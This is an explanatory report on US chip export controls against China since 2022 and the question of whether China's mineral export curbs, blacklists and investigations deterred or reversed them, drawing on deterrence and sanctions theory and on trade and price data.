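# Whether Chinese countermeasures deterred or reversed US chip export controls

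## US chip controls and China's countermeasures, 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences, which it normally refuses, for sales to China of the most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. It has since tightened those rules several times, loosened some and suspended one. China has responded with countermeasures, meaning state actions taken in response to US trade or technology restrictions, such as export permits for minerals, investigations of American firms, and blacklists. On 30 October 2025 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed that each side would suspend some of its measures for a year. The two governments have since extended this Busan truce into January 2027. Whether the countermeasures changed American policy is disputed, and the answer depends largely on which rules one counts.

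### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It requires sellers to apply for a licence and rarely forbids a sale outright. It announces in advance how it will treat applications, and under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, identifies this as how the so-called bans work in practice.

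The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can loosen a control by granting licences, without changing the rule. In August 2025 it approved sales of the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for China, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). A later legal note from the Congressional Research Service (2026) discusses licence fees and Nvidia's more powerful H200.

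The US can require an export licence because of the product, its intended use or the buyer. BIS names restricted buyers on the Entity List, which covers foreign companies, institutes and people whom US officials have reasonable cause to connect with activities against American security or foreign policy. A committee of the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments, sometimes with the Treasury, decides who goes on it. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) explains that the committee adds a name by majority vote but removes one only unanimously, so a single department can block a removal. The list had a well-known gap: its restrictions applied only to the firms and subsidiaries it named, so the rest of a corporate group could go on buying. BIS addressed this in September 2025 with the affiliates rule, which extended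 the restrictions to companies that listed firms own by 50% or more.

Many of the world's chips are made outside the United States, and BIS applies its controls to them through *Foreign Direct Product Rules*. Goods from a foreign factory are subject to US licensing if the factory used specified American technology, software or equipment and the seller knows the goods are meant for a restricted buyer or use. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea use American machines to make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, so they need a US licence to ship advanced versions of it to China, just as their American rival Micron does. BIS used such a rule in 2020 against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip-design company, and from 2022 it extended the method to whole categories of goods. Every high-end chip has some direct or indirect connection to the United States, according to the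 legal summary *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*, and in 2022 China made no substitutes of equal quality.

### What Washington restricted between October 2022 and January 2025

BIS announced the opening package on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It put high-performance chips, and computers containing them, under licence for China, together with goods for Chinese supercomputers. It also went after China's own production. Suppliers now needed a licence to equip a factory in China that made any of the following:

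- logic chips (processors) of advanced transistor design at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND storage chips with 128 layers or more.

The nanometre figures refer to generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller figures for more advanced ones. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to licence applications for Chinese-owned factories and review those for factories owned by multinationals case by case. Americans could no longer support such production without a licence, wherever the equipment came from.

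Nvidia soon designed around the chip threshold. The 2022 rule restricted chips partly by how fast they connected to other chips, so the company cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS ended this workaround on 17 October 2023 in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). It dropped connection speed as a criterion and restricted any chip that exceeded either the existing performance threshold or a new limit on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its size. Subsidiaries anywhere in the world also needed a licence if their ultimate parent was headquartered in China. BIS restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and added 13 Chinese entities to its list. In response, Nvidia designed another set of chips for the Chinese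 market, including the H20.

On 2 December 2024, BIS targeted the tools and parts that China would need to build AI chips at home. *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on 24 types of manufacturing equipment, three types of chipmaking software, and high-bandwidth memory. BIS also added 140 names to the Entity List. Two new foreign direct product rules extended its jurisdiction to equipment made outside the United States, and for specified machines a single American chip inside was enough to trigger it. The core controls are the restrictions on advanced AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and advanced chipmaking equipment that grew out of the 2022 package.

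The Biden administration issued two more rules in its last week. The broader one, which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule (BIS, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025), dealt mainly with third countries through which Chinese companies might obtain chips or computing power. The United States and 18 partners could trade freely, most other countries received an allocation of chips, and licence applications for China still faced a presumption of denial. The rule also required a licence to export the weights (the learned numerical parameters) of the most powerful closed AI models, starting with those trained with 10^26 or more computing operations. The other rule covered foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. They needed a licence to export certain advanced chips unless a trusted designer vouched for the chips' performance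 or an approved manufacturer or packager verified how many transistors they contained.

The AI Diffusion Rule never took practical effect. Two days before companies had to comply, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the agency cited the rule's burden on American companies and the offence it gave to dozens of countries placed in its second tier.

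### China's tools

Most of the Chinese instruments belong to the Ministry of Commerce. Its main authority is the Export Control Law of 2020, which allows China to take countermeasures when another country "abuses" export controls and to pursue violations beyond its borders. *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the resulting system as modelled in many respects on the American one. The law covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. China officially justifies its mineral controls on dual-use grounds, and some of its export controls are unrelated to retaliation. But Cory Combs, a supply-chain analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, told a US congressional commission in *Security Holism* (2025) that only a moderately sized subset reasonably meets the dual-use criteria, and that officials in Beijing had become more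 open about the retaliatory purpose.

Licensing is the mildest form of mineral control. According to China Daily's *Export curbs imposed on gallium and germanium*, exporters apply through the provincial commerce authority, and the ministry reviews their applications, sometimes jointly with other departments. Trade can continue, but each shipment needs official approval. A general licence, which covers repeated shipments to one customer, removes much of that burden. Through licensing, the ministry also learns who buys what, and Carnegie regards the early licensing rounds as a way for policymakers to map the trade.

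In December 2024, China's Ministry of Commerce banned, in principle, all exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamonds, and imposed stricter checks on graphite exports. The same notice also banned the export of any dual-use item to US military users.

The choice of minerals follows their uses:

- **Gallium and germanium** are by-products of refining other metals, such as aluminium and zinc. Manufacturers use them in semiconductor wafers, light-emitting diodes, solar cells and fibre-optic cables, as LexBlog notes.
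- **Antimony** goes into ammunition and night-vision goggles.
- **Graphite** is the largest component of a lithium-ion battery by weight.
- **Rare earths** are a family of 17 metals. Their best-known use is in powerful permanent magnets, which turn the motors of electric cars and drones, generate power in wind turbines, and go into the F-35 fighter.

China reportedly produces over 90% of the world's processed rare earths and rare earth magnets. Since 4 April 2025 it has required a licence for each export of seven rare earths (samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium) and related magnets. In October 2025 it extended the controls to more elements and to processing equipment and know-how. It also claimed authority over goods that foreign factories make with Chinese rare earths or technology, much as the US foreign direct product rule covers foreign goods made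 with US technology.

The ministry also keeps two blacklists. The export-control list is the closest counterpart to the US Entity List, because Chinese exporters may not sell dual-use items to companies on it. The unreliable entity list covers foreign firms that the ministry accuses of harming Chinese interests, and the ministry can bar them from trading with China and from making new investments there. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement*, counted more than 70 designations on the unreliable entity list since 2023.

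Several Chinese authorities investigate foreign companies. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles antitrust, and it can attach conditions to a merger and check compliance years later. In 2020 it required Nvidia, as a condition of a merger, to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors. In September 2025 it announced that Nvidia had violated the terms of that review. The Cyberspace Administration of China examines products for security risks and raised security concerns about the H20 in July 2025. The Commerce Ministry handles anti-dumping cases, which concern imports sold at unfairly low prices.

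### Measures by date

Several of these measures have not been repealed but are suspended. BIS extended its stay of the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). China's October 2025 controls are suspended until the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is suspended on a slightly later schedule, but its clause on military users remains in force, as the state newspaper Global Times reported in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). BIS's newest measure, the remote-access rule, covers foreign data centres that rent advanced computing power to Chinese companies. It also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's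 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

| Date | Government | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Oct 2022 | US | Controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment | BIS |
| 3 Jul 2023 | China | Licences for gallium and germanium, from 1 August | Combs |
| 17 Oct 2023 | US | Wider chip limits; foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms covered | BIS |
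| 20 Oct 2023 | China | Licences for graphite | Combs |
| 21 Dec 2023 | China | Ban on exports of rare earth processing equipment | Combs |
| 15 Sep 2024 | China | Licences for antimony take effect | Combs |
| 2 Dec 2024 | US | Controls on 24 equipment types and high-bandwidth memory; 140 Entity List additions | BIS |
| 3 Dec 2024 | China | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US; stricter graphite checks | Carnegie Endowment |
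| 13–15 Jan 2025 | US | AI Diffusion Rule; foundry rule | BIS |
| 4 Feb 2025 | China | Controls on tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | Combs |
| 4 Mar 2025 | China | 15 US entities on the export-control list; new unreliable-entity listings | Morrison Foerster |
| Mar 2025 | US | 42 Chinese additions to the Entity List | Congressional Research Service |
| Apr 2025 | US | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Congressional Research Service |
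| 4 Apr 2025 | China | Licences for seven rare earths; 16 more US entities on the export-control list | Morrison Foerster |
| 13 May 2025 | US | BIS declines to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | BIS |
| May 2025 | US | Licence requirement for chip design software | Congressional Research Service |
| Jul 2025 | US | Withdrawal of the design software requirement | Congressional Research Service |
| Aug 2025 | US | Approval of H20 sales to China | Congressional Research Service |
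| Sep 2025 | China | Antitrust finding against Nvidia | Congressional Research Service |
| Sep 2025 | US | 23 Chinese additions to the Entity List | Congressional Research Service |
| 30 Sep 2025 | US | Affiliates rule | BIS |
| 9 Oct 2025 | China | Wider rare earth controls, reaching foreign-made goods | Morrison Foerster |
| 30 Oct 2025 | Both | Busan truce | Morrison Foerster |
| Nov 2025 | Both | US stays the affiliates rule; China suspends the October 2025 controls and the December 2024 mineral ban | Morrison Foerster |
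| 9 Nov 2026 | Both | Stay of the affiliates rule and pause of the October 2025 controls extended to 10 January 2027 | BIS; AsiaOne |
| 19 Nov 2026 | US | Remote-access rule takes effect | Morrison Foerster |
| 24 Nov 2026 | China | Suspension of the mineral ban extended to 27 January 2027 | Global Times |

### Two readings of the record

One view is that Chinese pressure forced Washington to pause or relax its rules, and the evidence for it comes mostly from 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS dropped its licence requirement on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets, and reportedly held back other export-control actions during tariff talks. BIS also suspended the affiliates rule under the Busan truce, about six weeks after issuing it. Morrison Foerster observed that many considered it a break with past practice to let a trade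 negotiation change the timetable of a published BIS rule. Combs suggests that mineral restrictions might succeed where tariffs had not because they do considerable harm to American industry and comparatively little to China.

The opposing position is that Washington gave ground on ownership rules and design software but kept the most important controls, those on the best AI chips, the memory they need and the machines that make them. The AI Diffusion Rule was dropped amid protests from American industry and partner governments, which were not Chinese countermeasures. In November 2026, Morrison Foerster described a progressive expansion of the controls since 2022, "albeit in fits and starts". The remote-access rule took effect ten days after both sides had extended the truce. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as a way to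 stop Chinese customers from getting around the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

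## What would count as deterrence or reversal

People who agree on what happened can still disagree about whether China's countermeasures worked, because they define success differently and measure it from different starting dates.

### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means causing a government not to take a step it would otherwise have taken, while compellence means causing it to stop or reverse something it is already doing. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, because English had no obvious counterpart to "deterrence".

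A government that wants to deter announces its threat and waits, and if the threat works it never has to act. Compelling usually requires it to start the punishment and keep it up until the other side gives way. It must be able to withstand the harm to itself for that long, and it needs some kind of deadline, or the other side can delay indefinitely. It must also offer a way out because, as Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the book, the victim has to see that the pain depends on its own behaviour.

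China's mineral licensing is well suited to compellence. The Commerce Ministry can slow its permits while a dispute lasts and speed them up once it has what it wants. But a single measure can both compel and deter. Combs reads the mineral controls as Beijing's replies to foreign actions and also as intended warnings against further ones. On 16 January 2025, days before Trump returned to office, the ministry said publicly that it was ready to restrict more minerals. This deterrent threat did not prevent the new American tariffs of 1 February.

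Successful deterrence is harder to spot than failed deterrence because the rule it prevents never appears. Schelling points out that a government under a deterrent threat can always say it never intended to act. The Soviet Union never had to admit that NATO had kept it out of Western Europe, and, he adds, "no one can be sure" that NATO did. There may not even be a decision to find in the archives, because officials may never draft the rule if the threat is old enough.

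Compellence leaves more evidence than deterrence, since a government that gives in has to do something visible. Its motive can still be disputed for years. The United States removed its missiles from Turkey after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Schelling records a widespread suspicion that nobody could dispel that this was part of a bargain with Moscow. The suspicion later proved correct. Schelling also explains that such bargains tend to be quiet because giving in is less embarrassing when outsiders don't know exactly what the other side demanded.

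### Four outcomes in Washington

American controls can give way in four forms, which differ in what is left afterwards and in how easily Washington could restore the restriction.

| Outcome | What remains | What would restore the control | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal | Nothing | A new rule or order | The licence requirement for chip design software, which BIS withdrew in July 2025 |
| Stay | The rule, without effect until a set date | The date passing without an extension | The affiliates rule |
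| Licence under an unchanged rule | The rule, in force for every sale without a licence | Refusal of the next application | Nvidia's H20, from August 2025 |
| Rule never issued | At most an unpublished draft | Publication | The actions BIS reportedly held back during tariff talks |

Chinese pressure counts as deterrence if it caused officials to shelve a rule, and as compellence if it caused a repeal, a stay or a new licence, because Washington then changed something it was already doing. Some cases may involve both. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Weaponizing Interdependence*, credits Beijing with persuading the Trump administration to narrow certain proposed export restrictions. If that is right, part of a rule was never issued, though the rest may have been.

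The legal form of a concession is a poor guide to its size. A stay leaves a rule's text intact, but while it lasts the companies concerned are as free as they would be after a repeal. A licence can release large numbers of chips without changing any text, so anyone who follows only the published rules will miss it. Schelling notes that a side demanding lasting compliance needs some pressure it can resume, and a stay lets the government that grants it do so. China kept the same ability when it suspended its October 2025 controls instead of abolishing them.

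Success can also be partial. In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Daniel Drezner (1999) counts a compromise as a partial success if the coercing country gains more from the concession than it loses through the coercion. He also quotes David Baldwin, another sanctions scholar, who wanted analysts to adjust their scores for difficulty, as diving judges do. By that standard, making Washington abandon the core controls would count for more than making it suspend the newly issued affiliates rule, because it would take much more pressure.

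### Why visible clashes understate the effect of threats

Researchers studying economic sanctions faced the problem of unseen successes long before the chip controls. If a country would rather give in than lose trade, and it believes a threat to cut off that trade, it will give in before the cut-off, since it gains nothing by waiting. The threats that governments carry out are therefore disproportionately those made against targets that were determined to resist or thought the threat was a bluff. A scholar who studies only these cases will conclude that sanctions seldom work.

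Drezner's book blamed the field's pessimism partly on its choice of cases, which were mostly famous quarrels between adversaries, such as the UN sanctions on Iraq. He tested the point with numbers in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). The standard database at the time contained 116 cases, and only five of them had ended at the stage of a threat. Drezner used other records, of American threats over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, because in those fields an official procedure puts the threats on paper. They gave him 195 episodes:

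| | Episodes | Target made significant concessions |
|---|---|---|
| US threatened sanctions but did not impose them | 135 | 66.7% |
| US imposed sanctions | 60 | 41.7% |

The success rate is 59% across all 195 episodes, but 42% if only the sanctions that Washington imposed are counted.

These disputes were mostly over matters such as market access and fishing methods, and the United States always made the threat, so the percentages do not carry over to Chinese pressure on American security policy. Drezner's book suggests that such pressure would achieve less, because a country that expects many more quarrels with the same opponent fears that conceding now will weaken it in the next one. Adversaries therefore threaten each other readily and concede little. His model predicts moderate concessions between them if the sanctions hurt the target much more than the sender, and minor ones if they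 hurt both about equally. On that reasoning, China could normally hope for partial American retreats at most, and the survival of the core controls would not be surprising.

The selection problem means that some successful threats go uncounted, but it isn't evidence that China deterred any particular rule. Washington leaves most possible rules unwritten for reasons that have nothing to do with China. Drezner adds that the record may also overstate how often threats work, since governments keep quiet about threats they expect to fail. A claim of deterrence therefore needs evidence that a rule was on its way, such as a draft, a timetable, or an official's account of shelving it.

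### Chokepoints on both sides

China and the United States can threaten each other in this way because each controls something the other cannot quickly buy elsewhere. This is usually called weaponized interdependence, a term from the work of political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how companies looking for efficiency tend to route their business through a few hubs. For example, some 11,000 financial institutions send their payment instructions through SWIFT, a messaging service based in Belgium. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

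Besides its position, a state needs legal or physical control of the hub, and laws and agencies that can give orders to the companies running it. China's history with rare earths fits this well. China was close to a monopoly producer by 2009, according to the Carnegie Endowment, but it passed its Export Control Law only in 2020 and merged its lists of dual-use goods in late 2024. Combs observes that the early mineral controls came long after the American measures that provoked them, because the ministry was still building its legal and customs machinery. By late 2024, China could respond within a day or two. Its use of licensing to map the mineral trade is a panopticon effect.

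Carnegie places China's chokepoints upstream, in mineral refining, and America's downstream in the same industry, in the designs and technical skills of American and allied firms. It says both countries face the prospect of "mutually assured disruption". In 2019, Farrell and Newman wrote mainly about American power. In their 2025 Foreign Affairs cover story, *The Weaponized World Economy*, they argued that the United States was now subject to methods it had long used on others.

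Not all economic pressure works through chokepoints. The theory mostly excludes goods with many suppliers, and Farrell and Newman treat the power of a large market separately. China also used its market power in 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations says China shut out American goods and counted on farm states, which depend on Chinese buyers, to moderate Washington's demands. Market restrictions and mineral controls are both countermeasures, so a US retreat that followed them would be a Chinese success either way, but not necessarily a success for mineral controls.

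### Four tests for a claimed success

The theory of chokepoints explains who can hurt whom, but not whether the harm changed a policy. Four tests help to settle that question.

A Chinese countermeasure can have caused an American retreat only if the retreat came after the countermeasure, or at least after a credible threat of it. Lists of tit-for-tat moves often blur this order. In Combs's chronology, which runs to April 2025, the Chinese export controls typically follow American or allied actions. This shows that China was typically the one retaliating, but not whether Washington then changed course.

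It also matters what officials said they were trading. The best evidence is a statement, made at the time, in which both governments name the same exchange. Failing that, an admission against the speaker's interest deserves more weight than a boast or a denial, because American officials have good reason to deny that they gave up a security measure under pressure, and Chinese officials have good reason to claim that the Americans did.

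Then there are rival explanations, of which four recur:

- Companies may have lobbied for the change. Carnegie attributes many of the loopholes in the American controls to "relentless and effective industry lobbying", and that lobbying needed no help from Beijing.
- The president may have wanted a successful summit, and avoided anything that might spoil it.
- Washington may have given up a control in return for something in the tariff negotiations, such as Chinese purchases or lower Chinese duties.
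- Officials may have changed their minds about what the controls are for, and decided, for instance, that Chinese firms should go on buying older American chips instead of developing their own.

Lobbying can be a separate explanation for US decisions, or the means by which coercion works. Schelling stresses that a government does not decide as one person does, and that the people most sensitive to a threat may hold no office. If a carmaker runs short of magnets and urges the White House to settle with Beijing, the countermeasure is working. But a chip company that wants to sell to China would press for a licence whether or not China had restricted any minerals. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which companies lobbied and when they began.

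The remaining test is the net position: what each side had gained or lost by the end, compared with a chosen starting date.

### How the starting date decides the answer

Take a curb that Washington imposes in late May and lifts in early July, as it did with chip design software in 2025.

| Starting date | In force at the start? | In force in mid-July? | American concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | No | No | None |
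| 1 June | Yes | No | Full |

The events are the same in both rows. Drezner's book helps explain why neither date is inherently right. Scholars commonly judged sanctions by whether they restored the situation before the quarrel, which he calls the "wrong counterfactual". The proper comparison is with what would have happened if nobody had attempted coercion, and a starting date is only a rough substitute for that. Counting from 1 June assumes that Washington would have kept its curb if China had applied no pressure. Counting from 1 May assumes that Washington would not have imposed the curb without Chinese pressure, which is reasonable if the curb was a reply to China's mineral restrictions.

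Whether China came out ahead also depends on the baseline date. With a baseline of 1 May, when China's rare earth licensing was already in force, the United States gained a promise of renewed magnet shipments and gave up nothing it had held at the start. With a baseline of 1 April, before that licensing began, China came out ahead, because by mid-July the United States had lifted its curb while China's licensing remained in force.

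Much of the wider disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. Since October 2022, Washington has added far more restrictions than it has removed, so the retreats of 2025 look like interruptions. If the comparison starts in early October 2025, just after the affiliates rule came out, the stay of that rule is clearly a concession. If it starts in August 2025, the stay only restored the conditions companies were used to. A claim about who won should therefore state its starting date, and it is stronger if it also holds for other dates.

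The hardest case to classify is a restriction that a government imposes in order to trade it away. If Washington never meant to keep the restriction, it gave up little by lifting it, and anything China gave in return was a gain. On that account, the United States compelled China. But officials can describe almost any restriction as a bargaining chip once they have given it up, so evidence from before the trade is more useful. A real bargaining chip should come with an early and clear offer to lift the restriction, since by Schelling's reasoning the pressure works only if the other side knows how to end it. Months of preparation on security grounds would suggest that Washington meant to keep the restriction.

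Even if Washington imposed an export control as a bargaining chip, lifting it may reflect Chinese leverage, because Washington might not have needed a bargaining chip if the mineral restrictions had not hurt. Trading the control away can also leave Washington at a lasting disadvantage that the control's start date does not reveal. Once Washington has exchanged one export control for minerals, Beijing has reason to ask for another. In Drezner's model, this kind of disadvantage is what makes adversaries so reluctant to concede.

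## Mineral curbs of 2023 and 2024 and the US rules that followed

Washington issued new chip rules after each of China's early mineral curbs. This suggests that the curbs did not deter Washington, although Chinese threats could still have narrowed or delayed the rules.

### Three rounds of curbs and rules

On 3 July 2023, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium would require licences. The Netherlands had restricted exports of advanced chipmaking machines three days earlier, and Japan had done so in March. According to CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths*, the requirement was a cautious first test of China's 2020 Export Control Law, and observers broadly saw it as retaliation against the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. BIS tightened its chip export controls anyway on 17 October.

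China announced export licensing for graphite three days after that, and for antimony in August 2024. The next large American package came on 2 December 2024, and it offers the best test of the three because reporters had described it in advance. Leonard, Hawkins and Mochizuki (2024), in *China promises retaliation if Japan expands its chip export controls*, reported on 2 September that Washington was considering curbs on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and measures against particular Chinese companies. All three were in the December package, although China's antimony licensing had taken effect in between.

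There is also little sign that China's mineral curbs delayed the US rules. The second US package came twelve months after the first, and the third came less than fourteen months after the second. The hesitation that did occur had a documented domestic cause. Leonard and colleagues found that US industry and some Democratic lawmakers were pressing the administration to reach an agreement with key allies before restricting US firms further.

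The US government also had a public estimate of the risk. On 19 November 2024, the US Geological Survey estimated that a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce US economic output by $3.4 billion (USGS 2024). BIS issued its rule two weeks later, and China banned sales of both minerals to American buyers the next day.

The AI Diffusion Rule and the foundry rule followed within six weeks of the ban, but they are a weaker test of deterrence. Officials could hardly have written the Diffusion Rule, which covered most of the world's countries, in that time, so the ban could at most have delayed or trimmed it. A government about to leave office is also hard to deter, because its successor will have to deal with the harm.

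On this record, China's mineral curbs of 2023 and 2024 did not deter any major US chip rule, though they may have led US officials to drop a clause from one.

### Exports and prices

The curbs interrupted trade. The Commerce Ministry said it was not targeting any country, but Chinese customs recorded no direct shipments of gallium or germanium to the United States from the day licensing began. *China's mineral export restrictions* (Wachtmeister, 2025) compared average monthly exports before and after the controls, excluding the chaotic first months.

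| Mineral | China's exports to all countries | Peak price rise in Europe | Direct exports to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, raw metal | −66% | 365% | None since August 2023 |
| Germanium, worked metal | −60% | 400% | None since August 2023 |
| Antimony oxides | −80% | 437% (antimony metal) | None since licensing began |
| Natural graphite, flakes | +2% | About 15% | Resumed at a lower level |

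Prices inside China mostly rose less than prices abroad. The price of gallium rose only slightly there and later fell, which gave Chinese manufacturers an advantage over foreign ones. Germanium prices rose in both China and Europe until the December 2024 ban, then diverged. Antimony prices were already climbing in both markets before China announced licensing requirements, so the controls explain only part of the increase. Graphite prices hardly changed. The graphite market is larger and has more suppliers, and demand from electric car makers was weaker than expected.

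These averages run to October 2025 and overstate what American officials had seen when they wrote their rules, because the squeeze on exports was tightest after that. According to *China Still Keeps Antimony, Germanium Exports to a Strategic Trickle*, a Reuters report, antimony exports were 88% lower in June 2025 than in January, and germanium exports were 95% lower. China was then cracking down on smuggling, with its main spy agency involved.

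The December 2024 ban changed less than its wording suggested. Direct sales of gallium and germanium had been zero for sixteen months, so some traders expected little difference, according to Fastmarkets' *China's tighter gallium, germanium export controls*. The ban's new provision prohibited passing the minerals to American buyers through third countries. *China's New Economic Weapons* (Medeiros and Polk, 2025) identifies this as China's first use of the extraterritorial powers in its 2020 law.

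### Why the harm stayed small

USGS's *Quantifying Potential Effects of China's Gallium and Germanium Export Restrictions* (2024) sets out in full the model behind the government's $3.4 billion estimate. The researchers assumed that China stopped all its net exports of the two metals for a year. They estimated how much other producers and existing stocks would supply and how far prices outside China would rise. They then applied the remaining shortage to tables of what 405 American industries buy from one another, and looked for the pattern of production closest to normal that the shortage allowed.

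| | Gallium | Germanium |
|---|---|---|
| China's net exports, 2022 | 159 tonnes | 35 tonnes |
| Fall in supply outside China | 39.5% | 5.5% |
| Loss of US GDP | $3.1 billion | $0.4 billion |

The gallium loss equals about 0.013% of US GDP. The separate losses from gallium and germanium add up to slightly more than the combined loss of $3.4 billion because they partly fall on the same industries. The combined estimate ranges from $1.7 billion to $9 billion. Losing germanium does less damage because other countries produce more of it and hold more in stock. Inventories alone could replace up to 58% of China's net germanium exports.

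In the model, higher prices cause only 6% of the gallium loss and 2% of the germanium loss. The rest comes from factories that cannot get the metal at all. A chip is worth far more than the gallium in it, so a manufacturer can pay several times the old price and keep producing. The model predicted a 26% rise in the price of germanium, but the European price rose by 400%. If shortages do cause most of the loss, even an increase of that size does little harm to the economy as long as manufacturers can still get the metal.

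Much of the banned material still reached the United States through other countries. BNN Bloomberg's *How U.S. buyers of critical minerals bypass China's export ban* (2025), a Reuters investigation, found that the United States imported 3,834 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, roughly as much as in the previous three years combined. Neither country mines much antimony and each has only one smelter, but both had become top-three customers for Chinese antimony. One Thai subsidiary of a Chinese producer shipped 27 times as much to the United States as a year earlier, though its shipping papers don't establish where the raw material came from.

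Gallium shipments are better hidden. The head of Gallant Metals, an American trading firm, told Reuters he obtained about 200 kilograms a month from China. He said agents bought it from producers, and a shipping company sent it through another Asian country labelled as iron, zinc or art supplies. He wanted 500 kilograms but feared that larger parcels would attract attention.

Such trade is hard to stop when the ban covers only one country. Licensed Chinese firms may sell to buyers everywhere else, the prices they get abroad give them a reason not to ask where the goods end up, and US law does not forbid the purchase. The Carnegie Endowment judged in February 2025 that the ministry probably lacked the practical ability to enforce the ban abroad.

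Trade statistics show the same substitution. Hendrix (2025) calculated in *China, Mineral Coercion, and US National Security Risks* that China supplied on average 63% of US antimony oxide imports from January to November 2024 and 6% over the following four months. The value of US imports roughly doubled over the same period, mostly because of higher prices.

The clearest evidence on industrial harm is consumption data. *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, a study by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, found that American gallium consumption rose slightly in every year of the controls except 2023. US buyers had started to diversify before the controls began, and China's share of their gallium metal fell from more than half in 2019 to about a fifth by 2022 as Canada, Japan and Germany made up the difference. They still depend on China indirectly, because foreign refiners need low-purity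 gallium as their raw material and China produces about 99% of it. The United States was safer in germanium because it had recycled scrap, a national stockpile, and Belgium and Canada as its main suppliers of germanium dioxide.

Sources disagree about how much Chinese gallium Americans were still buying directly. The Takshashila Institution attributes the recovery of US imports in 2024 to Chinese suppliers who had obtained licences, but Chinese customs recorded no shipments to the United States. Both countries' figures may be accurate, because American statistics record where goods originate and Chinese statistics record where they are sent. Chinese gallium routed through a third country could therefore appear only in the American figures.

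A shortage confined to a few weapons programmes might have worried Washington more than the small loss of GDP suggests. The Pentagon held a stockpile of germanium but no gallium, according to a 2023 Reuters report cited by United Nations University, and Takshashila Institution notes that manufacturers of military electronics cannot easily replace gallium-based chips. Any such worry did not stop officials from issuing the December rule.

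### The warnings to Japan

There is a stronger case that Chinese pressure influenced America's allies. In 2024 the United States wanted Japan and the Netherlands to restrict more chipmaking equipment, and above all to stop Tokyo Electron and the Dutch firm ASML from repairing advanced machines already in China. Leonard and colleagues, citing unnamed sources, reported that senior Chinese officials had repeatedly threatened Japan with severe economic retaliation if it agreed. Toyota privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing minerals it needed to build cars.

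This was textbook deterrence, a specific demand backed by the threat of a penalty. Japan had reason to believe the threat because in 2010 China had suspended rare earth shipments to Japan during a maritime dispute. American officials took the threat seriously enough to work with Tokyo on securing other supplies.

BIS's rule of 2 December 2024 then exempted Japan and the Netherlands from its new claims over foreign-made equipment. The sequence points to allied diplomacy rather than Chinese pressure as the cause. The draft already contained an exemption for allies in early September, when American negotiators were still asking both governments to impose matching controls. Allies considered the foreign direct product rule draconian regardless of what China did, and a senior US official said that Washington preferred a diplomatic solution. There was also precedent for allies to expect an exemption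 in return for cooperating. As CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* recounts, BIS had claimed authority over ASML's machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls.

The exemption also didn't give Beijing what it had asked for. Chinese officials had warned Tokyo against new Japanese controls, and the American rule left Japan free to adopt them. The warnings would count as a success if Japan had then refused, or had agreed to less, out of concern for its mineral supplies. The reporting from September 2024 supports only the more modest conclusion that Chinese threats made Japan's cooperation harder for Washington to secure, because it had to offer help with minerals as well as arguments about security.

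The Dutch case looks more like punishment that failed to deter. The Netherlands had been the main destination for China's raw gallium, and Wachtmeister found that these shipments stopped when China began requiring export licenses, a month after the Dutch curbs. By September 2024 the Dutch government was nevertheless planning to restrict some servicing of ASML's machines. China may instead have wanted to close a transit route for metal bound elsewhere, since Japan had adopted similar equipment curbs and still received some Chinese gallium.

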